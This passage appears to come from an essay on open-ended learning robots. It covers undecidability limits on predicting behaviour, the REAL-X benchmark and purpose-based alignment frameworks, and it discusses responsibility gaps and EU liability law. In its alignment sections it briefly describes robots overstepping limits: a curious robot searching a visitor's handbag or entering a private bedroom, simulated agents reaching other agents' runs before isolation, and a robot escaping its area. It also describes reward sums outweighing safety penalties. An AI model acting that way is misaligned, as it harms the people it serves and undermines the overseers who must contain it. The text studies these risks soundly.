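The same argument applies to robots. An engineer could write a controller that keeps the gripper closed while running program p on input x, and opens it only if p finishes. So no checker can decide, for every possible controller, whether the robot will ever open its gripper.

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, connect these results with open-ended evolution. They model an organism or population as a deterministic program whose state M changes step by step. A state is adapted to an environment E if a short program can work out E from it:

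K(E | M) ≤ ε

Here K is the length of the shortest such program, and ε is a limit on that length. For instance, on a grid with food at one position, an organism is adapted if a short set of rules can turn its genetic code into the food's coordinates.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues first consider a system open-ended if its complexity keeps reaching new highs. By common measures of complexity, a program that lists every string in order meets this definition, much as a counting machine meets the definition Sigaud and colleagues use. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues therefore define strong open-ended evolution, in which complexity must also never fall back significantly. Their measures of complexity give low values to both random and regular strings. One of them, sophistication, is roughly the length of the part of a string's description that captures structure rather than randomness.

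The main theorem is that if a system keeps returning to adapted states, and those states show strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can list the times at which the system is adapted. The proof is by contradiction. If an algorithm could calculate the time of the i-th adapted state, a program of fixed length could describe that state given only the number i. The program would contain nearly all the structure. For infinitely many values of i, the number is random and adds almost no structure, so complexity would keep dropping back to a low level, which strong open-ended evolution rules out. A further result is that any algorithm can find only a limited number of the adapted times.

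The theorem connects endless novelty to unpredictability, but only to unpredictability about when a system will be adapted. One can still find the state of such a program at step 1,000 by running it for 1,000 steps. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove what a program with strong open-ended evolution would be like, but their only example requires a solution to the halting problem, so no computer could run it.

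### Finite machines and deadlines

The halting problem and Rice's theorem concern all programs, with unlimited memory and time. A real robot has one program and a fixed amount of memory. If nothing from outside affects the robot and its program is deterministic, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. Running the program until a state recurs could therefore show whether the robot will ever open its gripper.

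That is little help in practice, because a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, far too many to run through. Setting a deadline helps more. If a robot's sensors have finitely many readings, whether it will open its gripper within an hour is always decidable, because one can run its program for an hour's worth of steps with every possible sequence of readings. But the number of sequences grows quickly. The AIBO's three yes-or-no sensors give eight possible readings after each action, so there are more than a billion sequences for just ten actions. Prediction is difficult here because it takes so much calculation, not because the question is undecidable.

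Finite memory also weakens the argument from open-ended evolution. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues assume that any system that does not repeat itself has infinitely many possible states. A robot with a fixed memory in a closed, finite world cannot increase its complexity forever, so the theorem does not apply to it. The argument that a real robot is practically unlimited, because it would take so long to repeat itself, does not rely on the theorem and again concerns how much computation prediction requires.

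Undecidability also doesn't rule out settling individual cases. As Bedau explains, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern in the Game of Life whether it will settle down. But people know that the R pentomino does. They can also prove that a lone glider will move forever, because the same shape reappears one cell further on after four steps.

Engineers can also choose a design that is easy to verify. For example, they can pass the learning program's requested speed through a small, separate program that replaces anything above 0.2 metres per second with 0.2. They can then prove, without knowing what the robot will learn, that the commanded speed never exceeds the limit. The proof covers only the command, so a broken motor controller could still turn the wheels faster. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can still reject any design that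 comes without a proof.

### Outcomes that the set-up rules out

The same kind of proof can bound the behaviour of the whole robot. The proof defines a set of situations, such as "the robot is on the mat", and shows that the robot starts in the set and that no action it could take from any situation in the set leads out of it. The robot then stays in the set forever, whatever it learns and whichever random seed it uses, because the proof covers every action it could pick.

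A robot that cannot walk is certain to stay on the mat only if none of its movements shifts its body at all. Suppose each bash with a leg makes the robot slip by a tenth of a millimetre. If it bashes once a second for a day and always slips in the same direction, it travels 8.6 metres. If the directions are random, it will typically end up about 3 centimetres from where it started. Someone who had watched a few runs would think the robot could not leave the mat, but proving it would require fastening the robot down.

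Even when a process is irreducible, one can rule out some outcomes. Rule 110, a cellular automaton that can carry out any computation, was the only one of the 256 elementary cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible. Yet the pattern 01010 can appear only in its starting row, because no combination of cells produces it. One can therefore be certain that the pattern will be absent after a million steps without calculating any of them.

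Experimenters sometimes set rules that exclude certain outcomes. In *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots*, Kachler and Miras (2023) kept 30 simulated robots in an arena, each either predator or prey. Their rules prevented either group from falling below seven, so neither could go extinct, whatever the robots evolved to do.

A bound can also exclude things that people want. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which one version of a simulated robot arm could move only by sweeping its closed gripper across a table. Half of the 50 test tasks involved a shelf, and that version could not complete them however long it practised.

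### Does the novelty run out?

The *REAL-X* arm belonged to REAL (Robot open-Ended Autonomous Learning), a competition that tests what a robot has learned without a task. The arm has seven joints and a two-joint gripper, and stands at a table with up to three objects: a cube, a tomato can and a mustard bottle. It first spends 15 million steps, or nearly 21 simulated hours, with the objects. It receives no rewards or goals, and nobody puts the objects back after it moves them. The organisers then show it 50 arrangements it did not know about and give it 50 seconds to recreate each one. An object scores 1 if it ends exactly in place, 0.25 if 10 cm away and about 0.06 if 20 cm away.

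Cartoni and colleagues built a series of programs for this test that remember the effect of each action and later chain actions together to reach a goal. These are their best scores with one object, averaged over 30 repetitions:

| What the robot had | Random actions | Best REAL-X program |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions and a ready-made sweep | 0.021 | 0.216 |
| Camera images and a ready-made sweep | 0.021 | 0.234 |
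| Camera images and direct control of its joints | 0.038 | 0.149 |

The programs learned something but were far from mastering a table with one object on it. With two objects, the version tested with camera images and the ready-made sweep scored 0.095, compared with 0.060 for random actions. Cartoni and colleagues concluded that no existing system could do truly open-ended learning, and thought the test might remain a challenge for years.

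More practice did not solve the problem. With the ready-made sweep, the robot acquired most of its ability in its first 2,000 actions, and its score levelled off at about 8,000. The researchers then added a form of curiosity, a network that predicted which actions would change something on the table. The robot went from hitting the object about once in six actions to about half the time, but its score rose only from 0.222 to 0.234. Cartoni and colleagues suggest that it needed new kinds of action, such as more precise ones, rather than more of the same. The test counts only where the objects end up, so the robot may still have been doing new things after its score levelled off, but anything it was still discovering was of little use for the tasks.

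Artificial evolution shows similar plateaus. Marocco and Nolfi's robots, for example, gained no new signals after the first 20 of their 2,000 generations. Kachler and Miras say that their predators and prey demonstrate open-ended evolution, but their evidence is about adaptation. Of the predators that caught prey, 72.5% had inherited their controllers, compared with about 66% expected by chance. Of the captured prey, 65% had inherited theirs, so the prey had not become better than chance at escaping. Evolved predators also approached prey faster than random predators did, but they gained this lead within the first 1,000 of 6,000 seconds. None of the four measures counts new behaviours, so the experiment cannot show whether new ones kept appearing.

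A plateau in the number of strategies can end, however. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, about 270 million games passed between the hiders learning to lock the ramps and the seekers first surfing on boxes. A plot of the number of strategies during that time would have been flat, and an observer could reasonably have concluded that no new ones would appear.

The 2020 verdict also predates robots and simulated agents that use large language models, which start with far more knowledge than the *REAL-X* arm. The 13 agents on the island are an example, but 30 hours each was too short to show whether their novelty would eventually run out. Zhu and Van Roy's result about finite sets of actions suggests that, if each movement always has the same effect, a robot on a fixed mat with a fixed list of movements will run out of novelty unless someone gives it a new object.

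## Responsibility and alignment when the outcome cannot be foreseen

An intrinsically motivated robot in a home encounters new objects all the time, including some that its owners would rather it left alone. It may search a visitor's handbag because it cannot yet predict what is inside, drop glasses to learn how they break, or enter a bedroom that the family wants to keep private. It can do these things without any fault in its program, because a full handbag offers more to learn about than an empty floor.

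Engineers can prevent some unforeseen behavior by limiting what the robot can physically do, but this also makes the robot less useful, since one fastened to a table cannot tidy a house. Several research groups are therefore trying to steer what a robot learns without giving it a list of tasks.

### Purposes, desires and goals

The EU-funded project PILLAR-Robots has built a framework around the idea of a "purpose". According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project wants robots to learn more autonomously but also to acquire knowledge that is relevant to real applications. The framework has three levels:

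- Purposes belong to people. A purpose is what a designer or user wants the robot to learn, do or avoid, whatever the surroundings. An example is "one to three pieces of fruit in a container".
- Desires belong to the robot. A desire is an objective as the robot's program represents it, and the word implies no feelings. Designers build in some desires, called needs, such as keeping the battery charged or gaining new knowledge. The robot learns others, called missions, from its users.
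- Goals belong to a particular setting. The same purpose might mean apples in a basket in one kitchen and pears in a carrier bag in another.

A purpose also has a utility, a number for how much the person values each result, and the robot's mission should inherit these numbers. In a given setting, let G_person be the set of situations that fulfil the person's purpose, and G_robot the set that the robot's program treats as fulfilling its mission. Ideally,

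G_robot = G_person

If G_robot contains situations not in G_person, the robot will work towards results that nobody wants. If G_person contains situations not in G_robot, the robot will overlook results that somebody wants. The second error makes the robot less useful but is usually less dangerous than the first.

If a person just wants the fruit off the table, the robot needs to reach only one of the situations in G_person reliably. Open-ended learning is meant for a person who plans to give specific instructions later and so needs the robot to master as many of these situations as possible.

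### Sorting fruit

Suppose the purpose is "fruit sorted into different containers", and the robot sees two apples, two pears and two containers. It identifies the objects with its camera, checks which are fruit and which are containers, and generates a goal that would fulfil the purpose, such as an arrangement with the apples in one container and the pears in the other. It can then practise producing that arrangement.

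Four pieces of fruit can be put into two containers in 2⁴ = 16 ways, two of which separate the apples from the pears. But the user may have wanted to separate ripe fruit from unripe. If one apple and one pear are ripe, a different two of the 16 arrangements do that, and a robot that sorts by kind would always get it wrong, however skilful it became. The framework's developers note that a user and a robot can share exactly the same sentence as purpose and mission, but may connect its words to different things because language is ambiguous.

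A handbag is also a container, so if a visitor leaves one open on the table, a robot that fills it with pears has fulfilled the purpose as stated. The user can then add an "avoidance purpose", which gives some results a negative utility.

The developers describe an imaginary user who first rewards a robot with 1 point for visiting a person during the day. This gives the robot no reason to stay away at night, and it sometimes visits then too. The user then adds a penalty of 10 points for visiting at night and a reward of up to 1 point for recharging at night. A robot that visits the sleeping person and then recharges fully gets −10 + 1, or −9.

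The user learns that a prohibition is missing when the robot does something that should have been prohibited. That is tolerable if the robot wakes somebody up, but not if it knocks over a pan of boiling water. A prohibition can also fail because its penalty is too small. If the program adds up all the points, 11 rewards of 1 point outweigh the penalty for one visit at night. Designers can prevent this by ranking the desires, so that the robot must satisfy its safety desires before it considers any others. But almost every movement carries some risk of damage, so they still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The ranking also protects only against dangers for which somebody has written a safety desire.

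The current version of the framework includes proofs of the conditions under which a robot's purposes match people's. Engineers therefore know what they must establish, but they need experiments to determine whether a particular robot's camera and language software meet the conditions in a particular kitchen.

### Blue cubes and green cubes

So far the experiments have been modest. Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested whether a purpose can focus a curious robot's practice. A simulated arm stood on a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. The user gave it a purpose by speech, either "learn to manipulate blue objects" or the same for green. The program then worked as follows:

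1. Speech recognition turned the sentence into text, and an object detector listed the objects on the table.
2. A language model picked the objects on the list that were relevant to the purpose.
3. The arm began its practice near one of those objects.
4. The program rewarded the arm for three things, with equal weight: reaching situations whose outcome was hard to predict, bringing its gripper within 15 cm of the chosen object, and lifting that object at least 5 cm.

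The researchers later tested the arm on 24 goals it had not been given during practice, each shown as a picture. Six were arm postures, two involved reaching a cube, eight pushing one, and eight putting one in a box. They compared the results with those of LEXA, the curiosity program they had built on, and with their own version of ALAN, a later program whose code was not available.

Given a purpose, the arm did better than the two other programs on the relevant cube and worse on the other cube. It also learned to put the relevant cube in a box, which the other programs had not begun to learn. The averages come from only three training runs per condition, or nine for LEXA, so they are a rough guide to the size of the effect.

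Cartoni and colleagues point out that the program never directly rewarded pushing a cube or putting it in a box. But it did reward lifting, which is a step in putting a cube in a box. One could test how much the purpose itself contributed by training another arm with the same rewards for all three cubes.

The experiment also tested only whether the arm could focus on an object, not whether it could avoid one. The arm had no instruction to leave the red cube alone, and a third of its reward still came from curiosity. The language model had to match a colour word to a list of coloured cubes, which is much easier than working out that a handbag is private. The researchers left tests on physical robots to future work.

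### Accepting some misalignment

Other researchers in the same project think that no method of this kind will ever work completely. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that full alignment with human values is impossible both in theory and in practice, and they consider two ways of trying to achieve it.

One approach to alignment is to build a robot that is a moral agent and chooses to follow moral standards. This may not be feasible, as the philosopher Kenneth Himma argues that it would require something like artificial consciousness. Even if it worked, the robot might choose values that differ from ours.

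The other is to give the robot a set of human values. Here they see four difficulties:

- Somebody has to choose the values, and it is impracticable for everyone to take part.
- A short list leaves a lot open to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts.
- People's values change over time.
- Engineers may be unable to encode the values with all their exceptions and background assumptions.

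These difficulties make it very unlikely that a general-purpose robot will satisfy everyone in every situation. They don't show that a fruit sorter bolted to a table must sometimes act against its owner's values, so "impossible" is too strong for some robots. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* makes a similar claim about a structural tension between open-ended intelligence and robust alignment. But the practical proposal in *Acceptable Misalignment* depends only on the weaker premise that nobody can be sure a robot will never misbehave.

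Van Lier and colleagues compare designing a learning robot to designing a playground. Children will fall however well a playground is designed, so the designer limits how far they can fall and puts something soft underneath. Van Lier and colleagues want roboticists to limit harm in the same way, and they set three conditions for deciding when the remaining risk, or residual risk, is acceptable.

The risk must be limited. Its size depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether small harms could add up. If a robot breaks something valuable once in 10,000 days, its owner may never notice a problem, but 100,000 such robots would break about ten valuable things a day.

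The risks of a robot whose learning cannot be predicted must be justified. Even a small risk can be unfair if it falls entirely on, for example, the workers who share a warehouse with the robot and had no say. People may also put up with a technology because they lack information or alternatives, so their use of it does not make its risks acceptable.

Finally, it must be possible to revise the assessment. Playground equipment that was once safe has begun to burn children as summers have become hotter, and a robot's surroundings can change just as unpredictably.

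The EU's AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, but it does not fully define "acceptable", and this is the gap the three conditions are meant to fill. (An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.)

### From the laboratory to the living room

People live with dogs and horses without sharing their values or predicting every movement. They manage because an animal's body, its past and its surroundings limit what it will do, so that animals, in van Lier's phrase, "act unpredictably in a predictable manner". On this view engineers should not rely on the robot to judge what is right. They should make its limits clear enough for people to adapt to it, and introduce it in stages:

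1. System alignment: Engineers test the robot and make its appearance fit its abilities. A robot with eyes that cannot see misleads people, and so does a humanoid like Boston Dynamics' Atlas, whose joints let it stand up in ways no human could.
2. Context alignment: Specialists such as practitioners, regulators and ethicists list what could go wrong in a particular place and role. They can approve the robot, reject it, ask for changes or have the surroundings adapted.
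3. Normative alignment: The robot starts work in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, first in a small area and under several overseers. They phase out unwanted behaviour and draw up an "authorized envelope" of behaviours that the robot may learn.
4. Individual alignment: People can use the robot at home, within that envelope. As with pets, some robots might require a licence. A monitoring team could remove a faulty robot, and insurance could compensate anyone it harmed.

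The main objection is that the second stage seems to require foresight, although the proposal was made because that foresight is lacking. Van Lier and colleagues reject earlier approaches to responsible design because these handle uncertainties rather than unknowns, yet their own proposal asks specialists to list possible incidents and estimate how likely each one is. They concede that the list will miss some. The proposal handles these omissions best where a limit does not depend on the list. For example, a cap on the force of a robot's arm reduces the harm from unforeseen incidents as well as listed ones.

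Trials in organisations also give limited assurance of safety. If ten robots work in a hospital for 100 days without a serious accident, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3 in 1,000 per robot per day. At that rate, 100,000 robots in homes could still have about 300 serious accidents a day. Expanding gradually helps, because 10,000 robots that work for 100 days without a serious accident lower the bound to about 3 in a million. But both figures assume that homes are like the places where the trials took place, and homes differ from hospitals in ways that affect safety, such as having more toddlers on the floor.

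It is also unclear how an envelope could restrict what a robot learns. A rule such as "do not lift anything hot" is easy to write, but the robot has to recognise hot things to follow it. The fruit sorter has the same problem of connecting words to situations. An envelope containing only behaviours that overseers have already seen would be easier to enforce but would leave little room for open-ended learning.

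The comparison with pets has limits too. People have lived with dogs for thousands of years, and one dog's bad habit doesn't spread to every other dog overnight. A manufacturer can install the same faulty update on all its robots in one evening, but it can also withdraw the update the next morning.

Nobody has yet put a robot through all four stages. The proposal also leaves open who would be responsible for overseeing them.

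### Safety before deployment, or alongside the research

The debate about open-ended AI in general involves the same disagreement over how much one must know in advance. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* argues that such systems pose risks that fixed-task systems do not. Its 2026 version, *Position*, names loss of predictability, emergent misalignment and difficulty in keeping control. The paper recommends oversight by people and programs, guidelines that change with the system, and continuous safety evaluations.

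Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential for superhuman intelligence, but they also see serious risks. They describe solving these safety problems as a minimum specification for any open-ended system worth building, because a system that people cannot understand or direct is not much use to them. They want researchers to work on safety and open-endedness "in tandem", since the solutions may depend on how the system works.

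These positions are closer than the titles suggest. A laboratory could follow both by building an open-ended robot, studying its risks, and selling it only after solving them. The positions conflict only if the laboratory work is itself dangerous or if some risks appear only after release. Both can happen. The agents on the simulated island found other agents' runs before the researchers isolated them, and Gaak reached the car park although nobody had deployed it.

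The definition of open-endedness that both papers use also implies that one evaluation before release is not enough. A safety certificate based on the robot's first 100 hours becomes less reliable as the robot keeps learning, so an evaluator who continues to observe the robot can judge its safety better than one who stops.

This advantage is of little use if the robot learns skills faster than anyone can check them. If it learns five skills a day and an evaluator needs a day to test each, then after 30 days the robot will have 150 skills and the evaluator will have tested 30. The manufacturer can hire four more evaluators, automate the tests, or block each new skill until someone has approved it. Blocking new skills is the safest option, but it slows the robot's learning to the evaluator's pace.

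### The responsibility gap

If a robot harms someone despite all this, who is to blame? The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004, in *The responsibility gap*, that sometimes nobody is. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Once a machine learns from its own experience, its manufacturer can no longer control or foresee what it will do.
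3. The person who uses it cannot either.
4. The machine is not the kind of thing that can deserve blame.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame for the harm it does.

Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic, so society would have to face this gap, which traditional ways of assigning responsibility could not close.

Premise 2 is true only if the manufacturer could not have predicted the behaviour with the knowledge and tests available to it. This is much harder to show than that the manufacturer didn't expect the behaviour. Researchers could have predicted many of the surprises they have reported, such as the mid-jump throw on the simulated island. Failing to think about an obvious danger is a reason to blame the manufacturer.

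Testing also changes what a manufacturer can foresee. A manufacturer that has trained 200 robots and found that three of them open handbags can no longer claim that this behavior was unforeseeable. It also cannot escape blame by training only one robot if a reasonable manufacturer would have trained more.

A common reply to Matthias is that people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular act. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame if it knocks over a child, even though they could not have known which child or when. Courts have reasoned similarly. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy who knocked one in was badly burned when it exploded. The House of Lords held their employer liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children might play, even though the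 explosion was not.

Some of the harms a robot might cause can be foreseen from what its body and surroundings allow. The manufacturer of a robot with a strong gripper can foresee crushed fingers, even without knowing what the robot will be trying to do. This argument covers most physical injuries, because a moving machine can hurt someone in only a limited number of ways. It is less convincing for harms that depend on meaning, such as when a robot picks up a private phrase and repeats it to a guest.

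Even if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm, someone chose to release a machine whose behaviour they could not predict. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for choosing to drive. Likewise, a manufacturer that knows its robot will keep learning in unknown ways controls the decision to release it, and can foresee that doing so is a risk.

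Matthias could answer that this reply drops premise 1, because it blames the manufacturer for whatever follows from releasing an unpredictable machine, whether or not the manufacturer could have foreseen it. A more careful reply is that the manufacturer is to blame if releasing the robot was unreasonable given what the company knew, what it had tested and what limits it had built in. A company that tested thoroughly, capped the force of the arm and warned its customers might then not be to blame for a freak accident.

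So a responsibility gap can remain, but it is much narrower than Matthias's argument suggests, and ordinary accidents already leave a similar one. For example, nobody may be to blame when a carefully maintained tree falls on a car. Learning robots make it harder to tell a freak accident from carelessness, because the manufacturer may say it was surprised in either case.

### What EU law requires

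An injured person usually cares more about compensation than blame, and the law can provide compensation without assigning blame. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, and the 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones.

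The new directive explicitly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Article 7 requires courts judging this to consider, among other things, how the product is affected by its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's introductory text comes close to answering Matthias directly. It says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes, though this text only guides courts and is not binding by itself.

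The injured person still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is hard with learning robots, so a court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is at least likely.

Manufacturers keep a defence that resembles premise 2. They are not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although some countries may exclude this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a manufacturer's own ignorance is no defence. Showing that nobody could have predicted the particular behaviour may not help either. A court could decide that the defect was the robot's ability to learn dangerous things without any safeguard, and the manufacturer could have discovered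 that when it designed the robot. No court has yet decided such a case under the new rules.

The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, so a defective robot's manufacturer would have to pay for the broken glasses. Searching the handbag or entering the bedroom would not by itself lead to compensation, because the directive does not cover breaches of privacy. The owner would have to rely on other laws, such as those on data protection.

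While the Product Liability Directive applies after something has gone wrong, the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, sets conditions for selling a machine in the first place. It applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess hazards that could arise from the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable when it goes on sale. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy, the regulation sets further requirements for the control system:

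- It must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and somebody must keep these data for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

If a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when a person comes near, an independent body must also assess it before it is sold.

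The limit on movement space is easy to apply to an open-ended robot, and would keep it out of the bedroom if the manufacturer let owners mark rooms as forbidden. The limit to a "defined task" is much harder to apply, because the robot has no fixed task. If the manufacturer defined the task broadly, as "handling household objects", the limit would permit the robot to search the handbag. If the definition were as narrow as "putting toys in boxes", the robot could learn very little that the manufacturer had not specified. A purpose such as "learn to tidy up toys" falls between the two, but regulators would have to accept it as a task.

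Many home robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Those rules have no equivalent to the Regulation's list for self-evolving behaviour, so a robot arm that learns in a factory may have to meet stricter requirements than one that learns around children in a kitchen.
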